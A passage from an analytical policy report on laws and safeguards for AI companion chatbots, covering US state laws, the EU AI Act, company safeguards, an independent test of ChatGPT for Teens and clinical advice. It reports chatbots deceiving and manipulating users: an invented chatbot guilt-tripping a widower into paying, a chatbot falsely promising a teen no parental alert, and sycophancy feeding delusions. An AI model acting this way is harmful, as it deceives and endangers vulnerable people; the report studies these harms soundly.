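To handle this risk, California relies mainly on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store sends to the chatbot. This protects privacy better than New York's method because the company learns little about the user, but the signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the device. New York's method is harder for a teenager to defeat because operators can't accept a user's own claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one way of checking age, including one that avoids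 government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and must then delete the data. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies had only about two months to prepare.

### What the operator must do about suicide

Both of the first laws require a protocol for suicidal users that includes a referral to a crisis service. A company could obey the referral rule and still have a chatbot that helps a child conceal suicidal plans, as the Raines allege ChatGPT did. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 also requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide content. But the duty is to "maintain" the protocol, and a company could argue that it did so even if the protocol failed.

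The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) was much stricter. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it would amount to a ban. His reading was plausible, since no company can guarantee that a language model will never write something harmful.

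Adam's Law, the compromise, requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 chatbot behaviours, several of which closely match allegations in the lawsuits. The behaviours include discouraging a child from taking a safety concern to an appropriate adult, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, and encouraging the child to hide how much they use the chatbot. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of the bill, but OpenAI supported the final one.

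Under a new California law, a chatbot operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. A company could choose the crisis line every time, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. The operator has to tell a parent only once it knows that its conversations led a child to serious self-harm or death, and then only if practicable. The choice protects children whose parents are part of the danger, but a family like the Raines might still not learn of a threat in time.

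By default, a child will be able to chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with memory and push notifications switched off. Only a parent can change these settings. Evidence that safeguards weaken in long conversations lends some support to the time limit. But the limit does not cap the length of the conversation that the model processes, so a child who returns to the same chat every evening could build up thousands of messages without breaking it.

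Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap in special duties towards minors. It deletes those in SB 243, including three-hour reminders and measures against sexual content. Californian statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so these duties should lapse at the start of 2027, but most of their replacements don't begin until 1 July. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout, as do ordinary criminal laws on sexual material involving children.

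### New York's 12 prohibited features

New York's new law bans specific chatbot features instead of requiring reasonable efforts to prevent bad replies. The banned features include encouraging secrecy or self-harm, producing sexual material, simulating a personal relationship, expressing "personal opinions", and engaging in "flattery or sycophancy", which the law does not define. If a child asks about an essay and the chatbot replies, "I think your opening is excellent", the company may have violated the bans on both personal opinions and flattery.

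In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck, an analyst at the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, says such wording makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The trained researchers who labelled chat logs for Moore and colleagues had the same trouble, and often disagreed about how to label messages even with written definitions. California's wording, "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", still requires judgement but leaves room for honest encouragement.

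Another prohibition could make children less safe. The chatbot may not use anything personal that a child revealed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before, including information about the child's mental health. If a girl says on Monday that she wants to die and asks an ambiguous question on Tuesday, the chatbot would apparently have to ignore her earlier statement. The Raines complain that ChatGPT failed to connect messages in this way. A company might argue that separate monitoring software can still use the earlier messages, but the legislature should have written an exception, as California did.

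The law is also vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Courts usually uphold requirements that businesses disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is not human. But if a court accepts that a chatbot's output is speech, a ban on opinions and flattery restricts speech by its content, and New York would have to show that the ban was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The ban on portraying any human character, real or fictional, would be particularly hard to defend, since it seems to forbid a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson. The bans on encouraging suicide and on sexual content are much easier to defend, and a court could uphold them while striking down the others.

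### Who enforces the rules

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day under the first law and $25,000 per violation under the second. A single enforcer can concentrate on serious cases and ignore minor ones, such as an isolated compliment from a chatbot, which makes vague wording less dangerous. But an injured family cannot sue under either statute, even if the attorney general has other priorities.

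California's SB 243 lets injured people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also provides $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law, which takes effect at the same time, lets a court award up to three times the actual damages, with the increase capped at $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law*. Fixed sums matter most when many people each suffer an injury too small to justify a lawsuit otherwise.

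Adam's Law has no minimum award. A child who sues must prove actual harm, which for emotional harm means serious distress. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million.

These statutes let a family avoid some of the hardest questions in an ordinary injury suit. The legislature has already imposed the duty, so a judge does not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether *Nally* excuses a company from helping a suicidal user. The family must still prove that the company's violation caused the injury.

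Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. This rule is unusually easy to enforce because an official can check a transcript for violations without measuring anybody's distress, but it would not have helped most of the people in the lawsuits.

### Whether reminders and disclosures help

Reminders are easy to add and popular with legislators, but they would rarely appear when people need them. Even the heaviest user in the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI averaged less than half an hour a day. During the four-hour conversation that Zane Shamblin's parents describe, New York's rule would have required one notice at the start and another after three hours. SB 243 would not have required the three-hour reminder, because he was an adult.

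Most users already know they are talking to software, and being told so may not make them more sceptical. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read policy messages written by AI. When the messages were labelled as AI-written, most readers believed the label, but the messages were no less persuasive.

Telling users how a chatbot behaves looks more promising, since the experiments in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* and Chandra and colleagues' model both suggest that people resist influence better when they expect it. A notice saying "this chatbot tends to agree with you" might therefore help more than one saying "this chatbot is not human". Nobody appears to have tested either notice on people who are developing a delusion.

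The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot is not human may also deepen the distress of isolated people, some of whom confide in it for that very reason. This worry is reasonable but still mostly a hypothesis. It justifies testing different wordings before requiring one for every user, but not letting a chatbot claim to be a person.

California's first attempt to measure results will reveal little. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number could rise because more users were in danger, because the detection software improved, or because the chatbot became more popular. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine alone might have accounted for about 100 referrals. Legislators originally wanted independent audits but replaced them with these reports,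 and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243*.

Adam's Law brings the audits back, with the first due by January 2029. Auditors will check whether a company has suitable policies and follows them, which is easier to determine than whether children are safer. The full reports will be confidential, but companies must publish summaries. Operators with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. This spares small companies a large expense, but it would almost certainly exempt Character.AI, which faced more of the early lawsuits over children than any other company.

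Differences between state laws could provide better evidence. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that some states require reminders for minors every hour and others every three hours. If companies shared their data and did not adopt the strictest rule everywhere, researchers could compare how long children in each group of states keep chatting after a reminder. They would learn about habits much sooner than about suicides, which are too rare for such a comparison to detect a small change.

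### The GUARD Act and the fight over state laws

The GUARD Act is a federal bill that would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require every chatbot to tell users of all ages that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Senator Hawley's office says companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves or commit violence (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Record reports that the sexual-content offence applies only to knowing conduct (*Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). To prove that offence, prosecutors would therefore have to show what people at the company knew, as they would under California's law against encouraging suicide.

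The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. Civil liberties and privacy groups say its language is too broad. A complete ban would also take companions away from children who benefit from them. There is some evidence that talking to a companion chatbot relieves loneliness for a while, but it comes mostly from adults. The bill would still let teenagers use chatbots that do not act as companions, but this distinction is difficult to apply to a general assistant, which can act as a companion and also do other things.

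Congress has several competing proposals. The House passed a package of child-safety bills on 29 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the package differs from the Senate's versions. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals on chatbots and addictive design, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

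Families and companies both have much at stake in whether a federal law would add to state laws or replace them, which is called preemption. The GUARD Act would let states enact their own protections, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a broader Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress passed that draft, its exact wording would determine whether state chatbot laws survived and whether families could still bring ordinary injury claims.

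President Trump has also tried to discourage state regulation. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, however, and in it he called for a federal law that would leave child-safety rules alone.

The best argument for preemption is that 50 sets of rules would be costly to follow. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of laws would burden companies without protecting children well. Ambrose favours parental controls and narrow safeguards over age checks and bans. But the laws enacted so far are fairly similar, and New York's mistake about memory shows the value of letting states try different rules before Congress imposes one nationwide.

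### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited two forms of harmful manipulation since February 2025, and it protects adults as well as children. To prove a breach of the first prohibition, a regulator has to show that:

1. An AI system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect was to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
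3. The person consequently made a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused someone significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

Martin, the invented widower, bought a $240 subscription after his chatbot told him that his late wife's voice would fade if he left. Pretending to pass on her words is a deceptive technique. The company might answer that it did not act "purposefully", because the model had learned this behaviour in training. That answer may fail because, according to the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, a system can learn manipulative techniques without its maker intending it.

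Martin can also satisfy the second and third elements, because he had said he might stop and he paid immediately after the chatbot's warning. Harm is harder for him to show. A loss of $240 is not significant, but under the Act's preamble, significant harm includes serious effects on physical or mental health and harm that accumulates over time. If Martin became ill because he had stopped seeing his doctor, the regulator would have a much better case. The harm requirement probably also protects most apps that only make users feel guilty about saying goodbye.

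The second prohibition covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator must show that the system materially distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm, but does not have to prove deception or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Martin may qualify because he is 74. His grief alone might not qualify him, because the preamble's examples of a social situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. A user with long-standing schizophrenia probably counts as disabled, but someone who first develops psychosis during the conversations may have started them without any vulnerability that the Act recognises.

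A company that breaks either prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of that money would go to Martin. No regulator appears to have fined a chatbot company under these provisions yet.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers compensation instead. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. It should cover a model released in January 2027, but injuries from the 2025 versions of GPT-4o remain under the old rules. Courts will have to decide when an update turns an existing chatbot into a new product. If a country misses the deadline, its residents may have to wait to benefit from it, because a directive does not normally bind private companies until it becomes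 national law.

The directive defines software as a product, even when people use it over the internet as a service, which settles in Europe one of the main disputes in the American cases. OpenAI could not avoid strict liability there merely by calling ChatGPT a service. But information is not a product under the directive, so European courts may face the same argument as American ones over whether a complaint is about a chatbot's design or its words.

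The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which its preamble describes as certified damage that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. A diagnosed psychotic episode should qualify, but loneliness or a damaged marriage would not. This threshold excludes many of the problems that users and relatives reported to Morrin and colleagues, but it gives courts a clearer test than "manipulation" does.

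Claimants must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This would help a family that could not explain why a model produced a particular reply. It would help less if the dispute were over whether the user was already becoming ill, because the difficulty there is more medical than technical.

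### Italy's and China's approaches

Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika under the EU's general privacy law, not a statute on chatbots, so the case had to concern personal data. The authority could object that Replika had no valid legal basis for processing users' information, but it could not simply order the company to make the chatbot less flattering. When it fined the company in 2025, it found that the age checks introduced after its first order were still inadequate.

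Replika's history also shows that abrupt changes can hurt the people a regulator wants to protect. In February 2023, the month of Italy's first order, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users described losing a partner, and moderators of a user forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. New York's law allows a court to shut down an offending chatbot, and a judge who does so should consider requiring notice and help for dependent users.

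China's internet regulator proposed much more intrusive rules in a draft published in December 2025. Companies offering humanlike AI would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when they saw signs of addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours. They could not design their products to replace users' social lives. Children would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The draft would also forbid services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. That ban would have protected Martin from the start, but it would also take such services away from widowers who found them comforting.

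If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This goes well beyond providing a hotline number, and it would be expensive. Roughly 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent when talking to ChatGPT. If each of them needed half an hour of a worker's time, OpenAI would need about 15,000 full-time staff, which only a large AI company could afford.

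The loss of privacy may be the bigger objection. Companies would have to monitor every user's emotional state, under a government that also requires chatbots to follow its political line. Users who feared that a stranger would read their messages and call their families might stop mentioning suicide. A democracy could adopt the human response without monitoring every user's emotions. It could limit the response to explicit threats and restrict who could see the records.

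## Judging safeguards, clinical care and public reactions

The strictest American chatbot rules don't take effect until 2027, so users depend largely on safeguards that companies chose themselves. Outsiders can often pose as users to check whether a safeguard operates. Finding out whether it helps anyone is much harder, because that requires comparing people who had the safeguard with similar people who did not.

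### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the simplest change when it closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, because it then had to identify only which users were children and no longer which children were in distress. Minors could still read their old conversations and make videos. To judge the ban, outsiders would need to know how many teenagers stayed by claiming to be adults, how many moved to another app, and how the rest were doing. No published study appears to have followed them.

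OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and added protections. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their child's, block ChatGPT during certain hours and receive alerts about possible self-harm. Fortune (2026) notes that both the parent and the teenager must opt in. Experts told Consumer Reports that a teenager can avoid the controls by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in.

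In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced software that estimates whether an account belongs to a child, partly from the topics and times of its conversations. Adults mistaken for children can verify their age through an outside company. OpenAI had conceded that asking for identification was "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

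OpenAI also began routing some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Independent evidence gives this claim little support. When Moore and colleagues increased GPT-5.4's reasoning in *DelusionEval*, its rate of delusional replies fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Routing may still help by moving someone from an older model to a better one, but that benefit would not come from the extra reasoning.

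Adults can now nominate a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, software first looks for signs of serious self-harm risk. ChatGPT then warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case. mHealth Spot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions* reports that OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. This is less intrusive than alerting a stranger because the user chooses the contact in advance, but it doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate.

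### Whether safeguards now last through long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. In it, the company admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that its filters had let some harmful replies through because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

Two months later, OpenAI reported large improvements on its own tests, scored against its own standards. In difficult test conversations about psychosis and mania, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. Outside clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so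 a model's score depends partly on who judges it.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize warning signs spread over several conversations. A separate model writes short notes on earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult later. OpenAI said a wider set of updates had increased safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting rate, so the share of safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. New York's limits on chatbot memory may stop the company from using the safety summaries for children there.

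Independent testing suggests that the problem is only partly fixed. *DelusionEval* found that GPT-5.4 almost never helped users harm themselves or others, but was less likely to discourage self-harm when the conversation history was longer. An extra 100 messages also made it about six percentage points more likely to claim friendship, romance or a similar bond. OpenAI's figure of 95% could still be right, because its published long-conversation test involved requests for self-harm instructions, and refusing those is easier than continuing to argue against suicide after hundreds of messages.

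### An independent test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger protections for users under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts, so it could repeat the tests after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk". ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

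Before the tests, psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered in response:

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
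| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall in the share of replies with any resource amounts to about six replies, so it could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, is more worrying. ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions, such as whether the teenager was safe. But clinicians thought much of its advice was sound, and it mentioned hotlines far more often when teenagers asked about drugs. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the institute could not tell whether the teen settings caused the differences.

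The institute's most alarming finding was that its tests triggered few alerts to parents. Testers posing as four invented teenagers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. In the longer tests, which lasted weeks, parents received four. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious the teenager's latest messages are.

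OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It added this to its help pages only after seeing the test, so parents could not have known. Some of the test accounts had not been linked that long, but Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that alerts also failed well after three hours. Account type is another possible explanation, because the accounts that triggered no alerts were free, while those that did appear to have been paid. The institute could tell these explanations apart by repeating the test on free and paid accounts that had been linked for a week.

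A missing parental alert isn't always a failure. One of the invented teenagers, Amara, had an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. Alerting such a father might put a real girl in more danger, whereas a crisis counsellor or another trusted adult could help her.

Age prediction did badly too. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, discussing puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never moved the accounts to the teen version. A week may be too short for software that relies on patterns of use, but a child could have many dangerous conversations in that time.

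Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, each time in a single chat of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play, but it told one tester, "You don't have to stop talking to me," when she said that friends thought she talked to it too much.

Other companies' chatbots have the same problem as OpenAI's. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers.

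### When most alerts are wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk of suicide, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate. Of every 100,000 users, 150 are at risk and 99,850 are not. A detector that flags 90% of the at-risk users and 1% of the others gives 135 true alerts and about 999 false ones, so only about 12% of its alerts are correct.

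A company can improve on this by having people review the alerts or by making the detector stricter. The last two rows of this table use invented but plausible figures:

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 135 | 999 | 12% | 15 |
| Detector, then human review | 120 | 50 | 71% | 30 |
| Stricter detector alone | 75 | 10 | 88% | 75 |

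Human review is expensive at ChatGPT's size. With 800 million users a week, the first detector would produce about 9 million alerts weekly. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need almost 19,000 full-time reviewers. A stricter detector is much cheaper but misses half of the people at risk. That may be one reason the institute's testers saw so few alerts.

How accurate an alert needs to be depends on what happens next. If ChatGPT responds by gently asking whether the user is safe and giving a hotline number, 12% is good enough, even though about seven people read a message they don't need for each one who may need it. But people who see the hotline number constantly may stop noticing it. In the institute's test, ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, though none of the questions warranted them.

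If only 12% of alerts are correct, calling the police in response is unacceptable, because officers would visit about seven people by mistake for each correct visit. Such visits can be dangerous even when the alert is right. In April 2025, police shot dead a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who ran at them with a knife. He believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he had met through ChatGPT. Most people who write about suicidal plans will not act on them that night, so even a correct alert rarely identifies someone about to die.

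OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not report self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private. The high rate of false alarms is another good reason. The following month, Altman made an exception for children, saying the company would contact the authorities about imminent danger if it could not reach a parent. Alerting a parent is less intrusive than sending the police but more intrusive than giving a hotline number. Most parents would accept some false alarms, but a mistaken alert can reveal a secret or endanger a child like Amara.

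OpenAI treats threats to other people differently. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), staff review conversations that its software has flagged, and the company tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. The user need not have named a target, a method and a time. A 25-year-old Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean report by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The guilty plea suggests that OpenAI was justified in reporting him, though nobody can know whether he would have attacked her.

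One success does not show how often such referrals are right. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so 200 referrals is about one for every five million users, and the threshold for referral is probably very high. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be most useful if they included how many of the people it referred turned out to be dangerous, and how many users committed attacks without being referred.

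### What clinicians advise and ask

Clinicians can act before companies improve their software. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to use chatbots as a substitute for professional care and encouraged clinicians to ask patients about them. The association also worked with OpenAI on its Trusted Contact feature, which the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, welcomed because social connection protects people in distress. In *Psychiatric News*, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, the psychiatrist Adrian Preda discussed how colleagues should respond to psychosis linked to chatbots.

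A question such as "Do you use AI?" reveals little now that so many people do. The cases suggest more useful ones:

- How much do you use it at night, and how much do you sleep? Sleep loss can bring on psychosis by itself.
- Does it ever disagree with you? A patient who says no may be getting constant confirmation of a false belief.
- Do you think it is conscious, or that it has chosen you for something? This can reveal a delusion that the patient wouldn't describe as one.
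- Have you told it anything that you haven't told anyone else? Adam Raine allegedly confided plans to ChatGPT that his family did not know about.
- Has it suggested changing your medication? The parents of a Seattle woman who died after a seizure allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her epilepsy medicine.

How a patient uses a chatbot matters more than the number of hours, since someone may use one all day for work without harm. If the patient agrees, the clinician and patient can read part of a conversation together to check whether the chatbot said what the patient remembers. Hamilton Morrin and other researchers suggested in 2025 that a patient who has recovered from psychosis could write instructions telling the chatbot which early warning signs to look for. This would cost little and respect the patient's wishes, but it depends on the chatbot following those instructions months later,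 when the patient may be asking it not to.

Routine questions about chatbot use would also improve research. If clinics asked every new patient, researchers could compare users with non-users instead of relying, as the Danish team did, on what staff happened to write down.

### Parents' testimony and peer support

Parents have influenced politicians more quickly than they have influenced courts. Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and the mother known as Jane Doe testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Raine asked OpenAI to either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, introduced the GUARD Act the following month.

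The testimony was good evidence of what the families had seen and of how hard it had been to get answers. It was weaker evidence of what caused the harm, because the companies did not present their side and nobody cross-examined the parents. A hearing also leaves out families whose child benefited from a chatbot. Legislators could reasonably treat the parents' accounts as a reason to investigate and to require inexpensive precautions, but they could not learn from those accounts which precautions work.

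Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project in 2025 as a source of support, after a relative had a breakdown involving a chatbot. The project has since supplied many of the accounts that researchers have studied. Its members talk online with others who have experienced a delusional spiral or seen one in a family member. One member, the Canadian recruiter Allan Brooks, spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He began to doubt the discovery after Gemini, which he had not used in the earlier conversations, responded that it was almost certainly not real. Brooks later sued OpenAI.

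Peer support can reduce shame, and someone who has believed something similar may be easier to trust than a worried parent. But no trial appears to have tested peer support for people recovering from these delusions. A group whose members all blame chatbots may discourage someone from considering whether they have bipolar disorder or another illness that needs treatment. Peer support works best alongside medical care.

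### What users object to

Many users see the safeguards as the problem. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without warning, and users protested that they had lost a friend, a confidant or a writing partner. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people.

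The protests show that people were attached to GPT-4o, but attachment can come from real help or from dependence. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 30 said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot, but the same is true of reports of harm, so it would be inconsistent to believe one set of accounts and dismiss the other. A company that withdraws a companion should therefore give users time to prepare and let them keep their conversations.

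Users have also complained that OpenAI moved their conversations to a more cautious model without clearly telling them. Adults may reasonably want to discuss grief or write a violent novel without being treated as patients. An abrupt refusal can also feel like rejection to someone who has just confided in a chatbot. Some Character.AI users made similar complaints after the company tightened its filters in December 2024, saying the characters had lost their personalities. According to Rijo, OpenAI's newer rules go further, allowing the company to end chats when users fixate on violence and to withhold practical details about weapons even from teenagers who show no violent intent.

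The complaint about surveillance is the hardest to answer, because a company cannot detect danger in private conversations without analysing them. It can at least be honest about doing so. In the institute's test, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and could trigger alerts. A teenager who relied on that promise and then found it was false might never again confide in a chatbot, or perhaps in an adult. Companies should tell users, before any crisis, who may read their conversations and what would prompt an alert.

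### How news coverage affects reports and beliefs

News coverage helps people recognise what happened to them. A woman whose husband has spent a month trying to prove that he lives in a simulation may not connect this with his chatbot until she reads about a similar case. She may then contact a reporter, a support group or one of the law firms that, according to Frances and colleagues, now advertise for clients. Coverage can therefore reveal real cases and also make reports increase faster than the harm. Researchers can partly correct for this by counting cases by when symptoms began, though what people have read may still shape their memories.

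Headlines can also change the meaning of a finding. When the institute published its test, the Associated Press headline carried by ABC News said that "some" of the safeguards didn't work, while the headline of NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) said that "most" didn't. The figure in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) sounds damning but is hard to interpret. All 450 prompts came from one account, only 251 called for a crisis resource, and many concerned conditions that the alerts don't cover. A parent also wouldn't want a separate message about every sentence. The absence of any alerts on the new accounts was stronger evidence, despite the dispute over the three-hour delay.

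Specialists make similar mistakes. Frances and colleagues describe two verdicts against social media companies as victories over "Big AI", though neither case involved injuries caused by a chatbot. Readers could easily conclude that juries had already found chatbots harmful.

A news report based on a complaint is fairer if it also includes the company's answer, any earlier illness and how often the chatbot suggested help. Suicide prevention experts advise journalists not to describe methods or attribute a death to a single cause. Careless coverage may lead to more suicides. A 2020 review by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% after news of a celebrity's suicide, though not after reports of suicide in general. The families in the chatbot cases are not celebrities, but a few of the people who died have become famous.

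The coverage's effect on public opinion is less clear. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships and only 5% expected an improvement. The survey took place two months before the Raines sued, so the publicity about their son cannot explain those answers. Pew also asked about relationships, not delusions or suicide, and people can worry about lonely teenagers without believing that a chatbot could make someone psychotic.

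## How earlier disputes over persuasive media were settled

What people compare chatbots to largely determines what they conclude about the danger. Those who think the fear is overblown can point to comic books, which did not turn a generation of children into criminals, while those who think it is justified can point to cigarettes. In its announcement of the states' 2026 settlement with Meta, the Alabama Attorney General's office called it the largest state consumer-protection settlement outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s.

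It is fairer to choose the points of comparison first and apply them to every dispute:

1. Has anyone demonstrated a mechanism by which the medium could cause the harm?
2. How good is the evidence that it did?
3. How much control did the maker have over the feature that people blamed?
4. Do internal documents show that the maker knew of a danger?
5. Did the law protect the medium as speech?

Mechanism and evidence bear on whether the fear was correct, but control, documents and speech protection have more to do with who wins in court. A legal dispute can therefore end while the scientific question remains open. Four disputes are also too few to give odds. If three of the four fears were exaggerated, that would not make the fear of chatbots 75% likely to be exaggerated.

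### Subliminal messages

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for the audience to notice. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half over six weeks and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. He published no data, but the idea that advertisers could plant a wish in someone's mind frightened people, and American broadcasters barred the technique the following year.

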